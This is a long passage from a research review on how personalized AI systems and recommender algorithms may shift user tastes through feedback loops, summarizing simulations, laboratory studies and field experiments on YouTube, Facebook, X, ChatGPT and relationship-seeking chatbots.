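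With the example's numbers, "close enough" means that more than 87.5% of replies are encouraging and the taste vector is within 0.25 of (1, 0). The writer doesn't meet these conditions until round nine, so the theorem covers only the end of the process. We had to work through the rounds to show that a 55% start leads there.

Mixing in enough reference data changes the result. Wei and colleagues prove that there is then a single equilibrium, which the system reaches from any starting point, so an early accident no longer matters in the long run. Their condition is

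η · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ · e^(4τ)

L_p bounds how strongly a change in the current mix affects the next one, and L_w bounds the effect of a change in taste. At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so η must be below 1/357, or 0.28%, which means more than 99.7% of the training data would have to come from outside. Even if tastes never changed, the corresponding condition would require 99.3%.

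These constants describe the worst case, and the two-style example needs far less reference data. Suppose the reference data are half encouraging and half critical. Solving the two update equations for their fixed points shows that an even split is the only equilibrium whenever reference data make up at least a third of the total. If they make up a fifth, the starting mix still determines which style becomes more common, but the other doesn't disappear. A mix that starts at 55% encouraging settles at about 81%. The guarantee's condition is therefore sufficient but far from necessary, and it gives a developer little idea of how much outside data a real system needs. Choosing that data is a possible remedy, but it has its own problems.

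### What the experiments tested

Wei and colleagues ran the process with real generative models and simulated users. In the main experiment, an image generator made 10,000 pictures per round from ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. A formula selected 5,000 of them according to the current taste vector, and the generator trained on those. Without reference data, when the simulated user initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in the generator's output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, the output became mostly cats. When 90% of each training batch came from a balanced set of real photographs, the classes stayed close to even in both cases. With half real photographs, the share of airplanes levelled off at around 50%.

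A second image generator shifted in the same direction but more slowly, reaching about 59% airplanes in ten rounds. A small language model trained on news was producing more than 90% sports stories within ten rounds. Its results matched the theory less closely because its output was uneven even when it trained only on balanced reference data.

The stable runs also fall far outside the condition required for the guarantee. At τ = 5, the value used in the experiments, the condition allows fewer than one user-selected example in ten billion, but runs with one in ten were evidently stable.

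These experiments are better evidence about generators than about tastes. The simulated users began with a definite preference, so the experiments don't test whether an accidental imbalance can create one. The adaptation rate was only 0.01, so taste could move at most 18% of the way toward the system's output in 20 rounds. In the runs with 90% real photographs, the two generators produced similar pictures by the end, while most of the difference between the two users' tastes remained. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the concentration in the main runs came more from the training mix than from changes in taste. Raising the rate to 0.3 slowed the concentration, because the user's taste first spread toward the varied pictures being shown, which weakened the selection. The user's taste returned to airplanes once they dominated the output.

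More fundamentally, Wei and colleagues assume that taste moves toward the average output. They cite studies in which AI writing tools shifted people's views, but they don't estimate β from any data, and measuring how far real tastes move would require experiments with people. Their rule also leaves out boredom and everything else in the user's life. A writer who tired of praise, for example, would push the system back toward the middle.

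### Recommenders that narrow a user's interests

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) had earlier shown that the effect of the loop depends heavily on how users react. The paper models a user's interest in each item separately, as μₜ(a), which can grow without limit. In the simplest version, interest changes by the rule μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)·μₜ + b each time the system shows the item. If k is positive, interest moves exponentially away from its balance point. If k is between −2 and 0, as it might be for someone who tires of a favorite, interest settles at a fixed level even if the system keeps showing the item. The loop amplifies interest only in the first case, and which case applies is an empirical question.

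In their general theorems, Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of runaway interest. A user's interests are weakly degenerate if their distance from the starting point has no upper limit over time, and strongly degenerate if that distance grows to infinity and stays there. The weak form requires only that interest has some chance of rising whenever it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling whenever it is below. Jiang and colleagues call these conditions very mild. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because even an interest that usually drifts back to the middle can meet them. A long run of chance moves in one direction will eventually carry it past any limit, though perhaps only after an extremely long time. The strong form also requires high interest to rise on average and low interest to fall on average, which means it assumes that interests already reinforce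 themselves.

In one simulation, a recommender showed a user 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, up for some items and down for others. Ignoring the item changed interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. Every recommender designed to please the user soon concentrated on the five items that clicks reinforced most. A recommender that picked items at random also shifted the user's interests, but far more slowly.

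A recommender given the user's exact current interests changed those interests faster than two standard learning algorithms, which used some of their recommendations to learn what the user liked. The only faster recommender was one that was also told which items' clicks reinforced interest most. This supports the earlier concern that more accurate personalized reward models would act on induced preferences more reliably. Adding a little random noise to the first recommender sped up the change, because it sometimes recommended items with stronger reinforcement, but larger amounts slowed it.

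The only sure prevention Jiang and colleagues found was to limit how often the user sees any one item, which requires a constant supply of new ones. A video site may have that supply, but an assistant can't keep inventing new ways to respond to a draft. They also acknowledge that nobody can observe a user's interests directly, so applying the analysis to a real system would require a good proxy for them.

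Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that this analysis treats items as independent, whereas real recommenders use one liked item to predict that the user will like similar ones. They modeled a recommender that learns a list of user features and predicts reactions from them. Under mild conditions, the only resting point is a user with no preferences at all, which resembles the unstable 50% in the writer's example. From any other start, the learned preferences get stronger in every round. But this result follows almost directly from the assumption that users always like an item somewhat more than predicted if the prediction is favorable, and somewhat less if it is unfavorable. A recommender that corrects its predictions to match such a user's reactions has to keep strengthening them.

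### One user, a group, or everyone

When every writer has a separate assistant, chance events differ from one writer to the next, so writers who start with the same taste can end up at opposite extremes. A researcher could in principle detect this by comparing them. The population may stay varied even though each person's range of taste has narrowed.

A feedback loop can also form across a group of users who share a model. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which politically different people choose different AI systems, each system learns from its own audience, and the resulting differences reinforce the next round of choices. They base the first step on an experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to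 choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback. One model's audience was 90% Democratic and the other's was 90% Republican. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the paired models chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. The researchers didn't train any pairs on the same audience for comparison, so some of this disagreement may be random variation. But the average difference was in the expected political direction in all 15 runs. In a smaller test, drawing both models' feedback from the whole population instead of from separate audiences cut disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%.

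They then simulated 5,000 users and four systems over 100 rounds. Small initial differences between the systems grew, and the correlation between a system's first and last positions was 0.974. As in the writer's case, an early accident had a lasting effect, but here the effect didn't depend on induced preferences, because the simulated users' political positions stayed fixed and only the systems moved.

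The simulated users don't change, which also limits how far the systems can move. Each system moves toward the average position of its audience while a weaker force pulls it back to neutral. With the standard settings, it stops five-sixths of the way from neutral to that average. The writer's example has no such limit because the taste the assistant follows is also changing. Törnberg and colleagues also stress that divergence isn't inevitable. Their standard settings put users' sensitivity to political fit near the top of the plausible range, and nobody has yet tested whether people would notice the differences this kind of training produces.

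Personalization could reduce the pressure on systems to separate, because one system could answer each side differently. The split between audiences would then be inside a single product, where it is harder to see. In an exploratory test with one training run per model, telling a model whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican changed 19% to 24% of answers for one model family and 3% to 4% for another.

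If everyone shares one assistant, people become more alike. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that a shared model also converges when its users have different but fixed tastes. Wei and colleagues sketch a version with several groups whose tastes change, but leave open whether the groups would converge. They do in the simplest case. Suppose two writers with equal influence share the assistant that starts at 55% encouraging. One begins with a taste gap of 0.5 toward encouragement. The other begins with a gap of 0.5 toward criticism, enough to choose criticism in 62% of comparisons. Both tastes move halfway toward the same output each round, so the difference between them halves. By round 3 the second writer has lost the original preference for criticism and slightly prefers encouragement. A separate assistant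 would have exaggerated that preference until the writer wanted only criticism.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop of this kind for beliefs about facts. N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, every person gets fresh evidence, reports a current belief to the AI, and receives the AI's summary of everyone's reports. People treat that summary as independent evidence although it contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice. If the AI gives each person's report a weight of λ₁ and people give the AI's summary a weight of λ₂, each round trip multiplies the influence of old evidence by (N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂. When this product is 1 or less, the group finds the true number. When it is greater than 1, the influence of old evidence grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors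 dominate and the group becomes confident in a false number.

With a single user, this requires λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one side has to trust the other more than itself. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, but it is weak only if the AI adds up its users' reports. If the AI averages them, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1 for any number of users. They note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group.

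In simulations, 100 copies of a small language model discussed four contested topics with an AI authority that summarized their views. Their opinions converged near one extreme on every topic. Because language models played the people, this may reflect how such models respond to summaries more than how humans do.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations held over a year through a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over time, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety pointed toward a decline,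 but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues describe these results as early-stage evidence. Less varied messages also needn't mean less varied beliefs or tastes. Variety may also depend on how people work with an AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), a large crowdsourcing study of story writing and hypothesis generation, found that more fine-grained interaction and more varied AI agents help preserve variety across a population.

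A loop that includes everyone is also the hardest to detect, because there is no comparable group outside it. Qiu and colleagues therefore had to compare the periods before and after each switch to a new version. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways, and any of those differences could change what people write about, even if the new one had not been trained on users' messages.

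## Do recommender systems change what their users prefer?

In the model by Wei and colleagues, one number, β, sets how far a user's taste moves toward what the system shows, and they had to assume its value. Recommender systems are older than chatbots, and researchers have studied their effects with simulations, laboratory experiments, automated accounts and field experiments. But most of these studies measured something other than taste, so none of their results can be used directly as an estimate of β.

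Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish between revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Both are imperfect evidence of taste, since exposure bias affects clicks and the wording of a question affects answers. Franklin and colleagues argue that a change in behaviour still matters, because people often do something first and come to like it afterward. A shift in clicks could therefore be the start of a shift in taste, but a study that recorded only clicks would not show whether it was.

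### Behaviour that converges while tastes stay fixed

In one well-known simulation, users' tastes could not change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, created communities of 100 artificial users and added ten new items each round. Each user could see, on average, about 98% of an item's value in advance. To make users favor items higher in the recommended list, the simulation divided this visible value by the item's rank raised to the power 0.8, and each user chose the item with the highest result. Since 10^0.8 is about 6.3, a user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it looked more than 6.3 times as valuable.

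Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap in their choices as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. People with similar tastes should have some overlap, so the researchers compared four common types of recommender with an ideal one that ranked items by each user's true tastes.

When a recommender learned from users' choices only once, the overlap between similar users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When it relearned in each of 90 rounds, the overlap rose above the ideal level and kept growing for all four types of recommender. Users got no corresponding benefit, and the users it served worst tended to overlap most with their nearest neighbor. The likely mechanism is a feedback loop. Two users with partly similar tastes see the same items near the top of the list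 and choose them partly because of their position, so the next round's data make the two look more alike than they are.

The size of this effect depends on numbers that Chaney and colleagues chose for their simulation, so it can't be used to estimate the effect on real platforms. But the simulation proves that users' behaviour can converge without their tastes converging.

Analysts using real click data can also easily credit a recommender with behaviour it did not cause. By counting clicks on recommendations, they have estimated that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. That shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, so the true share could be much lower.

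### Ratings that follow the prediction on the screen

In a controlled experiment reported in *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) showed people a recommender's predicted rating for an item while they rated it. Participants' ratings moved toward the prediction whether or not it was accurate, though participants could detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on the same effect. In two of them, people rated a television program immediately after watching it, and their ratings moved in proportion to how far the researchers had altered the system's predicted rating. The prediction's influence also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, which suggests they treated the prediction as information and were not just repeating a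 number they had seen.

These experiments measured stated opinions, which are closer to taste than clicks are because someone who has just watched a program can judge it from experience. But the prediction may have changed only how many stars people gave for the same enjoyment. A rating given right after viewing also can't show whether the person will later choose more programs like it.

If a displayed prediction distorts only the ratings people report, the distortion fades as the system learns from new ratings, but a change in their tastes lasts. Suppose someone would privately give a film 3 stars, but the system displays a prediction of 4 and the person moves 30% of the way toward it, reporting 3.3. If the system learns only from that report, it will predict 3.3 for the next film of this kind. The person will then report 3.09, and the system's error will soon disappear, as it would with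 any proportion below 100%. If the experience has instead raised the person's private rating to 3.3, the new prediction is correct and the change will last.

### What automated accounts can measure

An audit records what a real platform recommends, often by using automated accounts. These accounts have no preferences, so they can show what a platform would recommend to a person but not how that person's preferences would change.

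Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, made such an audit more informative by comparing recommendations with what real people had watched. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose randomly from the sidebar, and one chose randomly from the homepage.

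For people who watched mostly centrist channels, the four accounts ended up watching similar material. For viewers of far-right channels, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched, and the gap was larger for more partisan viewers. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching the videos in a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

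Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has a moderating effect if it has any. They give good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 was not pushing these viewers toward more extreme videos, although the study's accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days. But the evidence doesn't show where the viewers' preferences came from. The researchers define a person's preference as the gap between what the person watched and what an account following recommendations watched. The person had been using YouTube with its recommender all along, so if earlier recommendations had given them a taste for far-right videos, this method would count that taste as their own preference.

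### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 participants for four experiments. In three of these, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Some participants received balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue. Others received slanted lists, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. Participants answered policy questions about a week before the session and again immediately after it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

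The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points as a share of what liberals watched and fell by 12 points as a share of what conservatives watched. But the slanted lists contained more videos from the participant's own side, and Liu and colleagues calculate that choosing videos at random from them would have shifted viewing by about 12 points. The change in viewing can therefore be explained without a change in taste.

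Liu and colleagues found that slanted lists barely changed policy opinions. Only two effects were significant, both in the same experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 in a conservative direction, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of participants moving one step on every five-point question.

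The survey could also detect persuasion. Among moderates who received slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos, and those that became more extreme had no more effect than those that stayed equally extreme throughout.

### Turning a feed's algorithm off, and turning it on

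Field experiments can last longer than a laboratory session and take place during people's ordinary use of a platform. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with reverse-chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization on issues or feelings about the two parties.

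In another experiment from the same collaboration with Meta, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. This did not change political attitudes, and neither did reducing reshared posts in a further experiment, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

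The participants had already been using the feed algorithm before the researchers turned it off. If its effects on their opinions last, turning it off would not reveal them, so the algorithm could have a larger effect than these results indicate.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this possibility by turning the algorithm on for some users as well as off for others. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched in either direction with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

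| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Holds an unfavorable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Combined index of political attitudes (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |

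Turning the algorithm on significantly affected every outcome except party identification and feelings toward the other party, while turning it off had no statistically significant effects. A small sample doesn't explain this difference, because the comparison for turning it off included about three times as many people. If turning it off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations, but it rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

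Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, 17.1% compared with 14.6%, and far fewer posts from news outlets. People who turned the algorithm on began following more conservative accounts, particularly those of political activists. People who turned it off kept following the same accounts. Because a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, it can still reflect choices that the algorithm influenced.

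The researchers checked this by recording what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Only 599 participants supplied feed data at this stage, so the estimate is imprecise.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers didn't turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Participants who turned it off had already used it for an unknown length of time, and the experiment can't show which accounts they had followed because of it. Participants had also chosen their original feed themselves. Those using the chronological feed had actively selected it, and people who do that might react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry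 remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A more direct test would turn the algorithm on for several weeks, turn it off, and remove the newly followed accounts for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

Another experiment on X, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), did change feelings toward the opposing party. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers changed the feeds of 1,256 people. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and the researchers' software moved these posts up or down. People who saw more of them felt two points colder toward the other party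 on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt two points warmer. Perhaps the change had an effect because it targeted one kind of post. Switching to a different feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

The main outcomes of all these field experiments were stated opinions. New information may change how someone sees the investigations into Trump without changing what they value or like to read. Following an account is better evidence of taste, since people are choosing what they will see, but it also depends on which accounts the algorithm has shown them.

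### What a null result can rule out

The experiments by Liu and colleagues make it unlikely that one session of slanted recommendations has a large immediate effect on the average person's views about gun control or the minimum wage. They can't show what happens after many sessions. Suppose each session shifts opinion by 0.01, which is too small for these experiments to detect. If half of the accumulated shift fades before the next session, the total levels off at 0.02. If none of it fades, 25 sessions produce a shift of 0.25, a full step on every five-point question. In Jiang and colleagues' model of recommender feedback, interests likewise either settle or become ever more extreme, depending on how users react to repeated exposure.

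Three months is much longer, and Guess and colleagues' results are good evidence that removing the algorithm for that long does not greatly change the average user's political attitudes. But the results don't show what the same people would have believed if they had never used the algorithm. Participants' friends kept their algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm could still influence what those friends read and posted. An average can also conceal a strong effect on a few people. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, political interest, education and YouTube use and found none, but they say they could not have detected a small, highly susceptible group with their samples.

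The outcomes a study measures matter as much as its duration. A feed could leave someone's position on gun control unchanged while making them enjoy angry videos about it more. The repeated policy questions in these studies would not detect such a change. To detect it, researchers would need to offer people from both groups the same varied selection of content after the experiment and see what they chose and enjoyed.

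### Users who train their feed

People also know that platforms learn from what they do. Someone may skip a song they enjoy because they don't want the service to recommend a hundred similar ones. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call this strategization in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. In their model, a naive user reacts to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable at the time. A strategic user also considers how the reaction will affect later recommendations, based on what they believe about the algorithm.

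Cen and colleagues tested this with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told half the participants that they would receive personalized recommendations at the end, and told the others only that the study was learning about people's musical preferences. Before a five-minute listening session, they told some participants that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, told others that it mainly used listening time, and gave the rest no explanation. The same algorithm chose the songs for everyone.

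Participants who heard that likes and dislikes mattered to the algorithm pressed those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who heard that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations pressed the buttons 3.6 more times than people who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. The researchers assigned people at random, so the groups should have had similar tastes. The first group therefore pressed the buttons over 80% more often than the second because of what they believed about the algorithm.

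One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people pressed the buttons to improve their future recommendations, the description of the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no significant evidence that it did, so some participants may simply have taken the description as a hint about which buttons were important. They argue that such a hint can't explain everything, because people who expected recommendations also used the player's pause, back and fast-forward controls more, although the instructions never mentioned them. In a survey afterward, nearly half of the participants reported behaving strategically on real platforms, for example by browsing in private mode or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

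Strategic behaviour makes changes in clicks, likes and follows harder to interpret, because people may act differently when researchers give them a new algorithm simply to adjust to its rules. For example, someone who switched to X's algorithmic feed might have followed an account partly to influence what the feed would show next. This problem affects the political survey answers less, since participants had no reason to think their answers would affect their feeds.

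Users who click strategically can also hide a real change in their preferences. A person who has come to enjoy angry political videos, but dislikes that about themselves, may avoid clicking on them so that the platform stops recommending them. The platform's data would then show no new interest, even though the person's taste had changed.

### What applies to a personalized chatbot

Some of these findings should apply to personalized reward models because they depend on how people respond to a system that predicts their tastes. If an assistant tells the writer, "You usually prefer encouragement, so here is an encouraging reply", it displays a prediction, much as the recommenders in the laboratory experiments did, and the writer may rate the reply more highly because of that label. A writer who picks critical replies only to keep them coming is acting strategically, much like the listeners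 with the music player. A reward model trained on these reactions would treat both the higher rating and the strategic choice as ordinary evidence of taste.

The experiment on X may also be relevant because a list of followed accounts, like a preference memory, can preserve the effects of earlier interactions after a company changes its algorithm. But X users choose whom to follow, whereas ChatGPT wrote most of its memories without being asked, so its users may be less likely to notice an old influence that those memories preserve.

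Chaney and colleagues' measure of convergence is harder to apply to chatbots because it counts how often people choose the same items from a ranked list, and a chatbot usually writes a new reply for each person. Researchers would have to compare the style or content of the replies instead. Users who see only one reply also can't choose a lower-ranked option, so exposure bias could be more severe than in the simulation.

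Other results depend on the catalogue and software. Liu and colleagues changed what people watched mainly by adjusting the proportions of existing videos in a list. YouTube's sidebar took roughly 30 videos to stop recommending far-right content because of how YouTube built that feature. A chatbot might instead act on an old note indefinitely, or stop using it as soon as the user deletes it.

Chatbots could have larger effects than the small ones found in these experiments. A chatbot can write for one person and respond to that person's objections, while a recommender can only select from material that other people have made, usually for a wide audience. A chatbot might still have less influence on taste in some cases, for example when a writer can judge its advice by whether a story improves.

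To measure a chatbot's influence, researchers would need to include people who have not used it before. The Center for Information Technology Policy's election audit switched off memory for existing users, which shows how memory affects the answers they receive. If a study with this design measured opinions or tastes and found no change, it would have the same problem that Gauthier and colleagues identified, because the assistant's earlier influence could remain in users after memory was switched off.

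## Do conversations with AI change what people want?

Researchers learn more about an AI's influence when they randomly assign who talks to it. Two teams have done this and then asked people what they would want next, which is closer to taste than most outcomes in the recommender experiments. Someone may choose an AI again because it turned out better than they expected (a change in belief), because they now enjoy it more while expecting the same help (a change in taste), or because they used it yesterday and do so again without thinking (a habit). New information might reverse the change in belief without affecting the taste or the habit.

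### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Like the human listeners, it was instructed to be supportive and empathetic, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had. After five minutes of texting, participants said whether they would rather discuss their next significant emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger.

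Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared both among people who had first wanted an AI and among those who had first wanted a human. Shi and colleagues therefore call the choice path-dependent, meaning that what people choose later is affected by an earlier experience, even one they didn't choose.

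The participants' first choices suggest that this result does not mean five minutes with an AI makes people want more AI. The paper reports how many people in each group had initially chosen an AI, so we can compare choices over time for the 944 people in the analysis.

| Conversation partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

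The AI group hardly changed overall, while the human group moved 17 points away from AI. The two questions were worded slightly differently, and a small overall change can result from larger changes in opposite directions. Still, most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found that they would do it again. Whether the AI induced a preference therefore depends on the comparison. A conversation with the AI raised the share choosing AI by about 25 points relative to a conversation with a stranger, but the effect relative to no conversation could be close to zero. The experiments can't test this because every participant had a conversation.

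### How much of the shift is learning?

Participants' ratings suggest that many of them were correcting their expectations. Before the conversation, they rated how supportive and how nonjudgmental they expected each kind of partner to be, on a seven-point scale. These two expectations were the best predictors of which partner they chose. Afterward, they rated the AI 1.07 points more supportive and 0.52 points less judgmental than they had expected. Those who had wanted a human now rated the AI as supportive as those who originally chose AI had expected it to be.

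People also found the human strangers who listened to them 1.23 points less judgmental than expected, though no more supportive. Those who had chosen the AI had expected a human to be much more judgmental than the AI, so this could help explain why the human group moved so far.

If learning explains the whole shift, it is not much of a worry, since people who have tried an option usually know more about it than people who haven't. But the paper's main text doesn't test whether the people whose beliefs changed most were also the ones whose choices changed. People who wanted a human but got the AI were also more likely to choose an AI next time than people who wanted a human and got one, even though they didn't rate the conversation as significantly more empathetic or enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. They were somewhat more satisfied with it.

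People's prior preferences also affected how they rated the AI. Those who had chosen it rated it higher for empathy and enjoyment than those who had not, even though a language model acting as judge found its replies equally empathetic toward both groups. A reward model trained on these ratings would score the same replies higher for people who already favored AI. If those people then saw more of such replies, their preference for AI could grow stronger even if the replies did not improve.

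### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned some of them personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both an AI and a human, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

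| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group used the same product for the same month and did not shift toward AI, so familiarity with ChatGPT can't explain the change in the other two groups. The open-ended group's preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's, although only 9.6% of its conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Shi and colleagues therefore slightly oversimplify when they say that preferences moved only when conversations turned personal. Perhaps a few personal conversations are enough, or perhaps people respond more strongly to conversations they start themselves. The shift away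 from humans was clearer in the personal group, the only one whose decline differed significantly from the non-personal group's.

Dropout may have affected these numbers. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained after the researchers excluded those who missed too many tasks or surveys or used the chatbot too little. People who disliked telling ChatGPT about their personal lives had a good reason to leave the personal group. The personal group also began 11 points more favorable to AI than the non-personal group, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce in groups of about 330. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting preference, which helps, but it can't correct for differences between the groups in how the people who stayed would respond to a month of such conversations.

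Some features of the conversations predicted the shift, including how often ChatGPT validated the user's feelings. Users who received validation one standard deviation more often than average had about twice the odds of choosing AI at the end. This is only a correlation, and someone who is already warming to AI may confide in it more and so receive more validation. The researchers also measured these preferences only at the beginning and end, so they could not tell whether users were learning what ChatGPT could do or developing a taste or habit. Learning should have produced most of the change in the first few days, while a taste or habit would have built up over the month.

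### Varying how much an AI seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour rather than comparing an AI with a human. This behaviour includes humour, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience, and signs of personal investment in the user.

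To control it, they used a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a language model's behaviour when added to its internal state. They trained the vector v on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one reserved, so that adding it made the first kind more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If h is the model's internal state at one of its layers, the altered state is

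h + λv

where λ sets the dose. The experiment used five doses, from −1 (very reserved) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (very relationship-seeking). A written instruction to be warm or reserved would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

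The two main trials included 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk with an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and each person's dose stayed the same throughout. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions roughly a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and gave half of them an assistant that remembered earlier conversations.

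At the first daily session, participants rated the relationship-seeking assistants 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking assistants fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points in total, while ratings of the reserved ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 in total. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to the reserved assistants. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

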